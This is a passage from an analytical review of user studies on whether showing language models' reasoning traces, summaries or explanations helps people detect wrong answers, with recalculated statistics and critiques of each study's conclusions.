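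Other AI models also struggle to tell which steps matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, reran small Qwen3 models 50 times from each step of their responses to mathematics problems to measure how each step changed the chance of reaching the same final answer. In one geometry trace, a sentence about a possible mistake in the setup did not change that chance. A similar sentence about a possible mistake in the coordinates of point A led the model to a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

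AI judges that read only the text were far from reliable at picking out influential steps. Training helped them much more on responses that ended in wrong answers than on those that ended in right ones. This fits the idea that traces are better for detecting wrong answers than for confirming right ones, although the judges were looking for influential steps, not mistakes.

The wrong answer usually developed during the written reasoning. The one model that Du and colleagues tested with reasoning switched on was already likely to give its wrong answer before the first step in only 12% of its wrong responses. It drifted towards the wrong answer in 59% and jumped to it in one step in 24%, so a reader may find no single sentence where the reasoning failed.

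### How readable people find R1's traces

People also find raw traces tiring to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) showed people five questions about facts in a passage, each with an answer and some reasoning. Four groups of 25 each saw a different kind of reasoning: R1's raw traces, summaries of those traces, explanations another model wrote afterwards, or short traces a program built from the relevant facts.

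On a five-point scale for how well participants could follow each step, R1's raw traces scored about 3.4, summaries 4.5, explanations 4.3 and the program's traces 4.8. Participants rated the mental demand of reading the raw traces at 4.65 out of 5, compared with 2.9 for the summaries and 2.3 for the program's traces.

These ratings measure how clear the reasoning seemed, and participants did not have to find errors. Participants who read summaries also agreed more strongly that the reasoning had no major gaps (4.5, compared with 3.3 for the raw traces), although a summary leaves out most of the original. That impression of completeness could hinder a user looking for mistakes.

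## Do people catch more wrong answers when they see the reasoning?

Researchers have found little sign that seeing a model's reasoning helps people catch more of its wrong answers. In a 2026 experiment, people who read raw traces accepted as many wrong answers as people who saw no reasoning, although they accepted more of the right ones. In another, people who solved logic problems with a model's help scored no higher when they saw a summary of its reasoning, and lower when they saw a full trace. In a third, students noticed nearly all the errors planted in short, easy pieces of reasoning, but in every format, including the plainest.

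### Judging answers to problems that are too hard to check

Palod and colleagues showed each participant eight exam problems with answers from DeepSeek's R1, four right and four wrong. One problem was to integrate x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2, with four answer options. For each problem, participants first said whether they could solve it, then saw R1's answer and judged whether it was right. They earned $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

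Each participant saw one of five displays throughout, with about 25 people per display:

- the answer only
- R1's raw trace and the answer
- a summary of the trace in under 250 words, which GPT-4o-mini wrote
- a one-sided explanation, in which DeepSeek-V3 argued that the answer was right
- a two-sided explanation, in which DeepSeek-V3 gave reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong

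DeepSeek-V3 wrote both kinds of explanation from only the question and the answer, so neither is R1's reasoning. For the one-sided explanation, it was instructed to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

The displays differ in how much a reader could check. For the integral, the raw trace shows the integration by parts line by line and includes a recheck of the symmetry rule that simplifies the problem. The summary mentions both steps but omits the working, and gives the result "after performing the necessary calculations". A reader could find a mistake in those calculations from the trace but not from the summary.

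The last two columns of the table are not in the paper but are calculated from the acceptance rates, using the formulas for d-prime and c. A negative c means that people lean towards accepting answers.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | Sensitivity (d-prime) | Acceptance bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
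| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

The problems were chosen to be so hard that people who saw only the answers could hardly tell right from wrong. People who read the raw trace accepted about 15 more right answers in every 100, but the same number of wrong ones as the answer-only group. The trace therefore did not help people catch errors, but it may have helped them recognise right answers.

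### Was the raw trace "persuasive but not informative"?

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are correct. Their figures fit this conclusion for the one-sided explanation, which raised acceptance of right answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong ones by 4, but not for the raw trace.

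With the trace, people accepted 54% of the wrong answers. They would have accepted about 70% if the trace had only made them more willing to accept answers, so that sensitivity stayed at 0.16 while acceptance of right answers rose to 75%.

However, the sample is too small to establish that the trace was informative either. Each rate in the table comes from about 100 judgements. The difference in d-prime between the raw trace and the answer only is 0.41. If every judgement is treated as independent, the 95% range is about −0.1 to 0.9, which includes both no improvement and a large one. Detecting a difference of 0.41 reliably would take about 75 people per display, or more if judgements by the same person are correlated.

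The similarity between 54.2% and 54.0% is equally uncertain. By the same rough method, the true effect of the trace on acceptance of wrong answers could be anywhere from a fall of 14 percentage points to a rise of 14. Four of the eight problems were also the same for every participant, two with right answers and two with wrong ones, so half of the judgements about wrong answers in each group concern the same two problems.

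The significance tests in the paper's appendix compare the two-sided explanation with each of the other displays. None compares the raw trace with the answer alone, which is the comparison needed to support the phrase "not informative". The appendix also gives a 95% range for the share of correct judgements under each display. The ranges overlap, at 46.1% to 60.1% for the answer alone and 53.6% to 67.0% for the raw trace.

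Palod and colleagues also write that traces significantly increased false trust, their term for the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But in their table, false trust was highest of the five displays when participants saw only the answer, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% with the raw trace. In a footnote, they attribute the high answer-only figure to participants' limited knowledge.

False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, fell when people saw the raw trace, but they did not catch more errors. They accepted 110 answers in the baseline, 52 of them wrong, and 129 with the raw trace, 54 of them wrong. The share fell only because they accepted more right answers.

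Signal detection theory may explain why people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones but accepted no fewer wrong ones. After seeing the raw trace, people were more sensitive to the difference but also more willing to accept any answer, and on wrong answers the two changes cancelled out. With the trace's sensitivity and the baseline's acceptance bias, they would have accepted about 68% of right answers and 46% of wrong ones, almost exactly the rates for the two-sided explanation.

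### Arguments for and against the answer

On these figures, people who saw the two-sided explanation told right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who read the trace, but were less inclined to accept answers. Palod and colleagues instead describe the two-sided explanation as the only display that genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They also call it the only one with which people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than in the baseline, but people who saw the summary also did both, by smaller margins.

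The best evidence for the two-sided explanation comes from a regression that accounts for differences between people and between problems. The odds of a correct judgement were 28% lower when people saw only the answer than when they saw the two-sided explanation (p = 0.032).

A simpler comparison in the same appendix is less favourable, with an advantage of 7.3 percentage points and a 95% range from −2.6 to 17.0, so the true difference could be zero. A regression that allows for differences between people would normally give a less certain result than a simple comparison, but here it gave a more certain one. The improvement therefore seems likely but unproven.

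The evidence is even weaker for wrong answers alone. People accepted 46.9% of them with the two-sided explanation, about 7 percentage points fewer than with the answer only or the raw trace, but neither difference was statistically significant in the regression. People did accept significantly more wrong answers with the one-sided explanation than with the two-sided one in the regression (p = 0.017), but the range for a simpler measure of the size of that difference again includes zero.

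The arguments against an answer do not have to identify a real mistake. R1's answer to the integral was right, and DeepSeek-V3's reasons for doubting it were slips somebody might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half or getting −1 instead of 1 for part of the calculation. Such reasons may make people less likely to accept an answer simply by reminding them that it could be wrong.

When a model is usually right, extra suspicion can lead people to reject or recheck many more right answers than wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and people behave as they did in this experiment. They would accept 675 right answers and 54 wrong ones with the raw trace, and about 609 right answers and 47 wrong ones with the two-sided explanation. The explanation would lead them to avoid about 7 errors but reject or recheck about 66 more right answers. That may be worthwhile when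 an error could be serious, as with a medical dose, but not for a crossword clue.

### Readers who knew the problem and readers who didn't

A trace might help some readers more than others. Before seeing R1's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. The table gives the share of correct judgements in each case.

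| Display | Knew the solution | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Raw trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

The trace helped people most when they did not know the solution. They judged about 47% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer, slightly worse than chance, and about 60% when they read the raw trace.

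Palod and colleagues recommend the two-sided explanation for people who aren't confident that they can solve a problem. It had the best results among people who thought they might solve the problem with time. But among those who couldn't solve it at all, the raw trace had the highest share of correct judgements and the lowest false trust (43.9%, compared with 45.9% for the two-sided explanation), although the gap is too small to matter.

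People who knew the solution did best with the answer only. Palod and colleagues had asked them to record their own answer first, and they could compare it with R1's. They scored 16 points lower with the raw trace and 18 points lower with the two-sided explanation, perhaps because the extra text made some of them doubt what they knew. But the reported percentages imply only about 35 such judgements with the answer only and about as many with the trace, so a gap of that size could easily be chance.

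### Traces that readers found unhelpful

After each judgement, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The raw trace had the lowest share of positive responses of any display, at 56.5%, compared with 83.0% for the one-sided explanation. Yet people judged answers more accurately when they called the trace unhelpful (66.7% correct) than when they called it helpful (55.8%).

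The reported percentages make it possible to work out the counts behind this result.

| | Reader found the trace helpful | Reader did not |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 113 | 87 |
| Right answers accepted | 55 of 62 (89%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 43 of 51 (84%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |
| Sensitivity (d-prime) | 0.20 | 0.82 |

People who found a trace helpful accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong. Those who found it unhelpful accepted far fewer, and most of the answers they rejected were wrong.

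Answers were wrong slightly more often when people called the trace unhelpful (49 of 87, or 56%) than when they called it helpful (51 of 113, or 45%). That difference could be due to chance, so it is not good evidence that a confusing trace is a sign of a wrong answer.

The order of the questions also matters, because participants decided whether the answer was right before they rated the trace. Someone who had just found a mistake would probably say that the reasoning had not helped, so catching the error might have caused the low rating rather than the other way around. Palod and colleagues warn against reading the higher accuracy as a sign of better explanations.

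The two-sided explanation had the opposite pattern. People who called it helpful judged 64.0% of answers correctly, compared with 50.9% for those who called it unhelpful.

### Solving problems with a model that is often wrong

Users who reject a wrong answer usually still need a right one, so Fernandes and colleagues measured how well people solved problems with a model's help. They gave 559 adults in the United States ten logical reasoning problems in the style of the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. In one problem, participants chose which of five statements most nearly parallels Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common.

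Participants had a chat window and had to consult the model at least once per problem before answering. One group saw only the model's answers, another saw a summary of the reasoning with the answer, and the third saw a full trace first, then could press a button to reveal the final answer or go on without it.

The models got five of the ten problems right, so a participant who always copied the model would score five. To do better, participants had to notice when the model was wrong and find the right option. They could also lose points by rejecting a right answer.

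| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 183 | 189 |
| Average score out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate of their score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Average overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |

Neither display of reasoning raised scores, although Fernandes and colleagues had predicted in writing that both would. The summary group scored about the same as the group that saw only answers, and the full-trace group scored 0.72 lower, about half the typical spread between individuals.

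The comparison of the summary with the answer alone is the more reliable of the two because both groups used GPT-5. It also has far more participants than any comparison in the exam experiment. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the summary's effect between 0.4 of a question worse and 0.2 of a question better (95% range). The summary is therefore unlikely to help enough for users to notice on problems of this kind.

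People took longer when they saw the reasoning. They spent an average of 43 minutes on the study with the answer only, 51 with the full trace and 59 with the summary. Ratings of mental effort were about the same in all three groups.

The lower score with the full trace is harder to interpret. That group used gpt-oss-20b instead of GPT-5, and the two models may differ in style and in the kinds of mistake they make. The button is another difference, and Fernandes and colleagues argue that it should have helped by letting people form their own view before seeing the model's answer. But it could also have lowered scores if some people went on without pressing it and missed correct answers from the model.

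The total score also can't show whether people missed more errors. A group could score lower because it copied more wrong answers, rejected more right ones, or found fewer correct replacements.

Participants' descriptions suggest that some stopped thinking for themselves. In the full-trace group, 35.3% described using the model as their main source of answers, compared with 27.5% in the summary group. Only 20.8% of the full-trace group and 28.6% of the summary group said they worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the model's. Another 10.4% of the full-trace group found the trace a burden, and one of them asked the model to "dumb it down".

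### Overestimating one's own score

Visible reasoning might also affect whether people notice their own mistakes. All three groups that Fernandes and colleagues tested overestimated their scores, by between 1.7 and 2.4 questions out of 10, even though the researchers had promised a bonus to anyone whose estimate was exactly right.

People overestimated their scores by significantly more when they saw the full trace than when they saw only the answer. The two groups' estimates were almost identical, at 7.91 and 7.92, so the overestimate was larger only because the full-trace group scored lower.

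Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. A useful trace would make people less sure of the answers they had got wrong. Fernandes and colleagues tested this with the AUROC, the probability that someone was more confident in one of their right answers than in one of their wrong ones. It was 0.59 with the answer only, 0.56 with the full trace and 0.59 with the summary, so neither the full trace nor the summary helped people tell which of their answers were wrong better than the answer alone did.

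Average confidence was about 80 out of 100 in every group. It exceeded the share of right answers by 19 percentage points with the answer only, 22 with the summary and 27 with the full trace. The Brier score, which measures how far confidence ratings are from the outcomes (lower is better), was 0.289 with the answer only, 0.296 with the summary and 0.342 with the full trace. Someone who expressed no opinion by giving a rating of 50 every time would score 0.25, which is better than the average in any of the three groups.

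Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people mistake a pleasant exchange for a sign that they did well. Participants who saw reasoning rated the system as more interesting and enjoyable, and those who gave higher ratings tended to overestimate their scores more. Enjoyment statistically accounted for part of the link between seeing reasoning and overestimating.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Participants gave the ratings after finishing all ten problems, so those who felt the session had gone well might have rated both the system and their own performance highly. The summary also increased the average overestimate by only 0.22 questions, which could be due to chance, so there was little increase for enjoyment to explain in that group.

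Participants who reported more planning, monitoring and evaluating of their own thinking while working with the model overestimated their scores slightly more (correlations between 0.15 and 0.18). The pattern also held for other measures of overconfidence, including the Brier score. Users' sense that they read the reasoning critically is therefore a poor guide to whether they did.

### Finding errors planted in short reasoning

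People do much better when the reasoning is short and the error is clear. Lim and colleagues asked 50 students to look for mistakes in pieces of reasoning, averaging about four steps, that GPT-5 had written for grade-school arithmetic, logic puzzles and questions about facts in a passage. The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats they were comparing. They then planted one error in some of the pieces, either a wrong calculation or a claim that contradicted the problem or an earlier step.

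Students chose the step they thought contained the error, or answered "No error" or "I cannot determine". In the table, a piece counts as flagged if the student chose a step or answered "I cannot determine".

| Format | Faulty pieces flagged | Sound pieces flagged | Right step, when the student chose a step in a faulty piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 15 of 25 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 21 of 22 |
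| Several separate attempts | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 30 of 41 |
| Plan, then execution | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 12 of 21 |
| Ordered subproblems | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 19 of 21 |
| Reusable template | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 12 of 23 |

Lim and colleagues highlight that students located 95.5% of the errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. That figure counts only the 22 faulty pieces in which students chose a step, and they located the error in 21 of them. It excludes two faulty pieces that students judged sound. Across all 24 faulty pieces, students located the error in 87.5%, still the highest figure for any format.

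The format made almost no difference to whether students noticed that something was wrong. They flagged between 92% and 96% of faulty pieces in every format, with direct answers near the top. For the direct answers, the researchers had not asked GPT-5 to explain itself, but its responses still contained steps in which they could plant an error. The experiment therefore can't show whether seeing reasoning is better than seeing none.

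Step-by-step reasoning seems to have helped people locate the error, but those who located it did not always understand it. Of the 21 students who found the right step in the plain reasoning, 10 also chose the right description of the error.

Some of the differences between formats may come from the problems used. Lim and colleagues planted errors in questions about facts only for the subproblem and template formats. The errors in the other four formats were all in arithmetic or logic, where they may be easier to locate.

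False alarms were 2.7 times as common with ordered subproblems (5 of 24 pieces, or 20.8%) as with plain reasoning (2 of 26, or 7.7%), but a few different responses would have removed the gap. Students had most often picked the subproblem format as the one that best helped them evaluate a solution critically.

The students also had an advantage that ordinary users lack, because each saw the same problem in all six formats, some with errors and some without. After seeing a correct version, they could spot a faulty step in another because its numbers differed. High detection rates in this setting may partly measure how well people notice that two solutions differ.

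### Why the results differ

Applying the d-prime formula to the students' responses gives a sensitivity between 2.2 and 2.9 for every format, compared with 0.16 to 0.57 in the exam experiment. The students judged steps and the exam participants judged answers, so the figures don't measure quite the same thing, but differences in how the researchers displayed the reasoning are too small to explain the gap.

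One reason is the kind of error. Lim and colleagues checked by hand that each faulty piece contained exactly one intended mistake, which a reader could find by redoing a calculation or rereading the problem. A model's own errors may not have a clear location, since a wrong answer can build up gradually, as it often did in the responses that Du and colleagues studied. R1's wrong answers in the exam experiment were its own, so they may have included gradual errors like these.

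Length probably also matters. A reader can check four steps in a minute or two, but R1's trace for the integral runs to several hundred words, and models can write thousands on harder problems. One participant who read full traces in the study by Fernandes and colleagues called the responses "so incredibly long" that reading them thoroughly would take too much time. Lim and colleagues cite research by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who found that people verify an AI system's output only when the effort is low enough. Fernandes and colleagues cite the same research for its prediction that explanations that take effort to read should reduce overreliance. The results for their full-trace group did not match this prediction, although the change of model and the button make this a weak test.

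The studies also differ in how well readers could check the answers themselves. University students can do grade-school arithmetic, so they could have caught many of the planted errors without seeing any reasoning. Most participants in the exam experiment couldn't check the answers. The LSAT problems fall in between, since people could beat the model on average but couldn't correct most of its errors.

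Fok and Weld (2024), whom both research groups cite, argue that explanations rarely help people make better decisions because they rarely let people verify the answer. The experiments mostly fit this view. People found errors when they could redo the step, and reading a long trace on a hard problem did not lower the number of wrong answers they accepted. The improvement among exam participants who could not solve the problems is a possible exception. They may have noticed something in the trace other than a mistake they could verify, but the experiment can't show what.

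The instructions may also have affected how closely people checked the reasoning. The students' question began with "If you believe there is an error in this reasoning" and asked them to name the step. The exam participants only had to judge whether the answer was right, although they lost money if they misjudged it. People solving LSAT problems were not told to look for mistakes in the trace, and their bonus depended on estimating their own score. Everyday users are probably most like this last group, since they use AI to get something done.

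Research on other kinds of AI explanation has also found benefits that depend on the answer being right. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si and colleagues, 2024) is one example. According to Palod and colleagues, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, right or wrong. The raw trace in the exam experiment may have worked somewhat better, because acceptance rose only for right answers.

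## Do long, slow or confident-sounding traces earn trust they do not deserve?

Visible reasoning makes people agree with a model more often, even when they have important information that the model lacks. Confident wording also makes people more likely to accept an answer and less likely to report a flaw. The evidence on length and waiting is weaker. In the one experiment that varied reasoning length, people agreed with the model about equally often whether they read one paragraph or three, but both texts were much shorter than an ordinary reasoning trace.

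Readers' trust is misplaced only where their response to a cue doesn't match the cue's relation to error.

### Agreeing with a model that lacks a key fact

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people acted as hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula determined the right decision from these ratings, weighting personality fit at 1.5, experience at 1.2 and education at 1. Participants learned from ten past decisions and earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

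The researchers never gave the model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, information about personality fit. They also withheld it from participants in the first 20 rounds, but showed it to them in the next 20 and told them that the model lacked it. They set the weights so that the model would be more accurate than people in the first 20 rounds and less accurate in the next 20. In every round, participants made a decision on their own, saw the model's recommendation and then made a final decision.

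One group saw only the recommendation, after a spinner with the words "AI is thinking". The other two groups also saw reasoning, either brief or extensive, which appeared word by word.

| | Recommendation only | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when nobody sees personality fit | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement when only the participant sees it | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
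| Rise in accuracy between the phases, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

In the first phase, more agreement with the model was usually good, since the model was the better judge. In the second, participants knew the most important fact about each candidate, which the model didn't know, yet reasoning still raised agreement by about 4 points.

That rise was larger partly because there was more disagreement to remove. Without reasoning, participants went against the model in 11.3% of first-phase rounds and 22.7% of second-phase rounds. Reasoning removed 12% to 18% of that disagreement in the first phase and 18% to 19% in the second, so it was at least as persuasive when the model deserved less trust.

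Chen, Gao and Liang conclude that visible reasoning crowds out what people know. All three groups became more accurate with the extra rating, but those who saw reasoning improved less. This comparison may overstate the harm, because reasoning also brought modest gains in first-phase accuracy, and a group that starts higher improves less even if it ends at the same level. If extensive reasoning raised first-phase accuracy by 1 point, for example, second-phase accuracy would be 2.2 points lower than without reasoning, not 3.2.

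The agreement figures also combine right and wrong recommendations, so they don't show how often people accepted each kind. Accuracy rose less than agreement, which is the best evidence that some of the extra agreement was mistaken.

Step-by-step text can help people when its contents are reliable. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) gave 98 people 40 claims to check and offered them advice in eight styles. Accuracy rose most with advice that worked through the logic step by step and advice that stated only the decisive evidence. The researchers wrote both from evidence they knew to be right, whereas users can't assume that a model's own reasoning is right. Each style covered only five claims, so some of the difference may come from the claims themselves. Participants preferred a third style, which brought in plausible, tangential context, so their preferences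 were a poor guide to what helped them.

### One paragraph or three

The length of the reasoning made no detectable difference to the hiring decisions. Agreement with the brief and extensive versions differed by less than one point in both phases. Each group made about 5,000 decisions per phase, enough to detect the 4-point effect of showing any reasoning, so an equally large effect of length would probably have shown up. The lack of a difference surprised Chen, Gao and Liang because earlier persuasion research generally found more elaborate arguments more convincing.

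But the researchers used prompts to condense Gemini's raw reasoning into both versions, because it was too long to read in a reasonable time. The prompt for the extensive version asked for three alternative reasons supporting the decision, written as if the writer were still working it out. The brief version kept one line of reasoning and had to end in a clear decision, without phrases like "difficult to decide". In the printed example, the extensive version is about 180 words long and the brief one about 60, while many full traces run to thousands of tokens.

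The condensed text can also leave out signs of trouble. In the printed example, the model must decide whether to hire a candidate rated 1 for education and 3 for experience. In the ten past decisions, two candidates had identical ratings, 3 for education and 2 for experience, but one was hired and the other rejected. This contradiction strongly suggests that the decisions depended on something the model couldn't see. The extensive version gives three reasons for rejecting the new candidate but doesn't mention the contradiction.

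Chen, Gao and Liang suggested that visible reasoning might make people more careful because traces naturally contain self-checks and signs of uncertainty. In support, they cite, among other work, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues of how a model's expressions of uncertainty affect users' reliance and trust. A text written to support a decision contains little of that uncertainty, so the hiring result applies best to products that show a tidy summary and less well to raw traces.

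Other experiments used real traces but did not isolate the effect of length. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, the summaries were shorter than the traces but also left out most of the working. Fernandes and colleagues changed the model as well as the display.

### Waiting for an answer

Chat users often notice a long trace only as a long wait. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested how people interpret the wait. In the study, 240 people in the United States did short writing and advice tasks, such as inventing a slogan or improving an email, with help from GPT-4o.

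Participants waited about 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of each response, which then appeared at the same speed in every group. They saw no reasoning and no message about what the model was doing. The delay was artificial, so it did not reflect how much work the model had done.

People rated the responses as more thoughtful after a longer wait, with averages on a seven-point scale of 5.76 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. They rated usefulness highest after 9 seconds. But their ratings of how far they trusted the information did not differ significantly between the groups.

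Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 63 said it made little or no difference to them, and 43 took it as a sign that the model was thinking. About 14% suspected a technical problem, and one person who waited 20 seconds wondered whether their internet had cut off.

Tan and colleagues excluded 63 people whose waits ran more than 20% longer than planned, which may have made the groups less comparable. The tasks also had no single right answer, so the experiment can't show whether waiting leads people to accept more errors.

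Evidence from compar:IA, a public website run by the French culture ministry, differs. Visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. From March 2026, when a question repeated an earlier one, the site chose at random between generating a new answer, which appeared on screen as the model wrote it, and showing a stored answer from the same model. Stored answers took a median of 0.3 seconds to appear, compared with 4.3 seconds for new ones.

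Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed the votes in *Worth the Wait?* and had decisive votes (for one answer, not a tie) from both kinds of display for 265 stored texts. The same texts won 57% of these votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once. Voters were also about 7 percentage points more likely to call a text incorrect when it appeared all at once.

One explanation is that people give credit for work they can see, so an instant answer looks like less effort. Another is that text is easier to follow as it appears. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the votes alone. Either way, whether an answer seemed wrong depended partly on whether it appeared all at once or gradually.

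For reasoning models, the site showed the reasoning text above the answer, and when the answer was stored, this text also appeared all at once. Stored answers lost about 19 points in pairs that included a reasoning model and 29 in other pairs, but the 19-point estimate is too uncertain to show that the two differ.

Once an answer was appearing gradually, taking longer did not detectably improve its chance of winning. Chen, Zhu and Zheng measured this using days when congestion at a model's provider slowed its answers for reasons unrelated to the question. Doubling an answer's time changed its chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points (95% range). Slow answers did make visitors slightly less likely to ask another question.

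The laboratory and website results may be compatible. Tan and colleagues compared a very short wait with longer ones, and ratings of thoughtfulness hardly changed between 9 and 20 seconds. The typical answer on the website took 20 seconds to finish. A very quick reply may look careless, but further delay may add nothing once a reply is already slow.

Earlier research on other algorithms is also divided. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a 2020 study by Efendić and colleagues in which people judged slowly generated predictions to be less accurate. Tan and colleagues cite work in which slower algorithmic advice seemed more accurate.

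Waiting time is a weaker sign of error than trace length, because a busy server or a higher effort setting also lengthens the wait. If long waits are at all associated with wrong answers, people who take them as a sign of deliberation are interpreting them backwards. But neither study measured whether waiting made people accept more wrong answers.

### Trust that follows the verdict

Readers' trust in reasoning can depend more on whether they like its conclusion than on its steps. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Critical or Compliant?* with 800 people and 400 social situations, each with an image and a short description. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, wrote a step-by-step explanation of whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Each participant saw one explanation and its verdict. The verdict matched the benchmark's label in half of the items and contradicted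 it in the other half.

The researchers left some explanations clean and planted one flaw in each of the others. The flaw was either an omission that removed a step the verdict depended on, a contradiction that reversed an earlier claim, or an invention that added a detail missing from the image or description. Participants answered whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

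| Explanation | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict | Trust in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invention | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Flaws reduced trust, and the flaws people noticed most often reduced it most. People who reported an error in a flawed explanation gave an average trust rating of 1.99. Those who missed it gave 3.12, almost as high as the rating for clean explanations. Omissions were the hardest flaw to notice, and Park and colleagues found that they were also the most common flaw in explanations from six current models.

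Participants' trust correlated much more strongly with agreeing with the verdict (0.82) than with reporting an error (−0.45). Explanations with an invented detail received a trust rating of 3.02 when their verdict matched the benchmark, while clean explanations received 1.97 when their verdict contradicted it. The benchmark's labels reflect the consensus of its annotators, so most participants probably agreed with the matching verdicts.

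People also reported more errors when the verdict contradicted the benchmark. They reported errors in 27% of clean explanations when the verdict contradicted it and 4% when the verdict matched. For explanations with a planted contradiction, the rates were 82% and 55%, respectively. Calculated from these rates, sensitivity to contradictions (d-prime) is about 1.5 with contrary verdicts and 1.9 with matching ones. Disliking the verdict seems to have made people more willing to report an error but no better at finding one, although each rate comes from only about 100 people.

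Some of this behaviour is sensible. A person who is sure that a conclusion is wrong has good reason to distrust the argument for it. An explanation that ends in the wrong verdict may also have a real fault other than the three kinds the researchers planted. The experiment also does not show that agreement made people look less closely, since noticing a flaw may have made them agree less.

Users most need a warning when a wrong answer looks right, but people reported the fewest flaws when the verdict looked right.

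Park and colleagues chose moral questions because readers have intuitions about them but can't look up the answer. A reader of a long proof may have no view of its conclusion, so the verdict would have less influence there. The explanations were edited versions of ordinary model output, not traces from a reasoning model.

### Sounding sure

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations, using words of doubt such as "might" and "perhaps" in some, moderate words such as "likely" in others, and words of certainty such as "definitely" and "obvious" in the rest. Participants reported an error in 50.4% of the doubtful explanations, 47.0% of the moderate ones and 40.5% of the certain ones. Tone had no clear effect on their agreement with the verdict or their trust in the system.

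Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording suppresses scrutiny, but these percentages appear to include explanations with no planted flaw. The percentages average about 46%, close to the 48% average for all four kinds of explanation in the table and well below the 58% for the three flawed kinds. Confident wording may therefore have made people less inclined to report an error whether or not there was one, rather than worse at telling flawed explanations from sound ones. But the effect was largest for omissions, so confident wording probably hid some real errors.

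Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, tested whether the wording of reasoning changes people's decisions. They showed each of 68 people six answers to factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Each answer came with short reasoning that was either sound or deliberately flawed. The reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty ("I feel very certain about how I think about this question"), one expressing hesitation, or neither.

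| | Answers accepted | Trust in the information (1 to 5) | Confidence in the decision (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence of certainty | 96% | 4.14 | 5.96 |
| Neither | 91% | 3.97 | 5.59 |
| Sentence of hesitation | 84% | 3.75 | 5.31 |
| Sound reasoning | 94% | 4.09 | 5.77 |
| Flawed reasoning | 86% | 3.81 | 5.47 |

Changing the closing sentence from hesitant to certain raised acceptance by 12 percentage points, and replacing flawed reasoning with sound reasoning raised it by 8. The closing sentence could not help distinguish sound reasoning from flawed reasoning in this experiment, because each version appeared equally often with both.

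These figures are not false acceptance rates, because accepting an answer with flawed reasoning is not always a mistake. In the published example, the answer is right in both versions. The flawed reasoning places Miami in California, then says it is on the Atlantic and correctly concludes that it is not on the West Coast. Some participants noticed such mismatches and said they became more wary. Sun and colleagues also write that flawed reasoning reduced trust more than showing no reasoning, but all of their conditions showed reasoning.

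The experiment also varied when the reasoning appeared. Participants saw it with the answer, after a delay proportional to its length, or only when they pressed a button. They accepted 89%, 95% and 88% of the answers respectively. The differences were not significant, but with only 22 or 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

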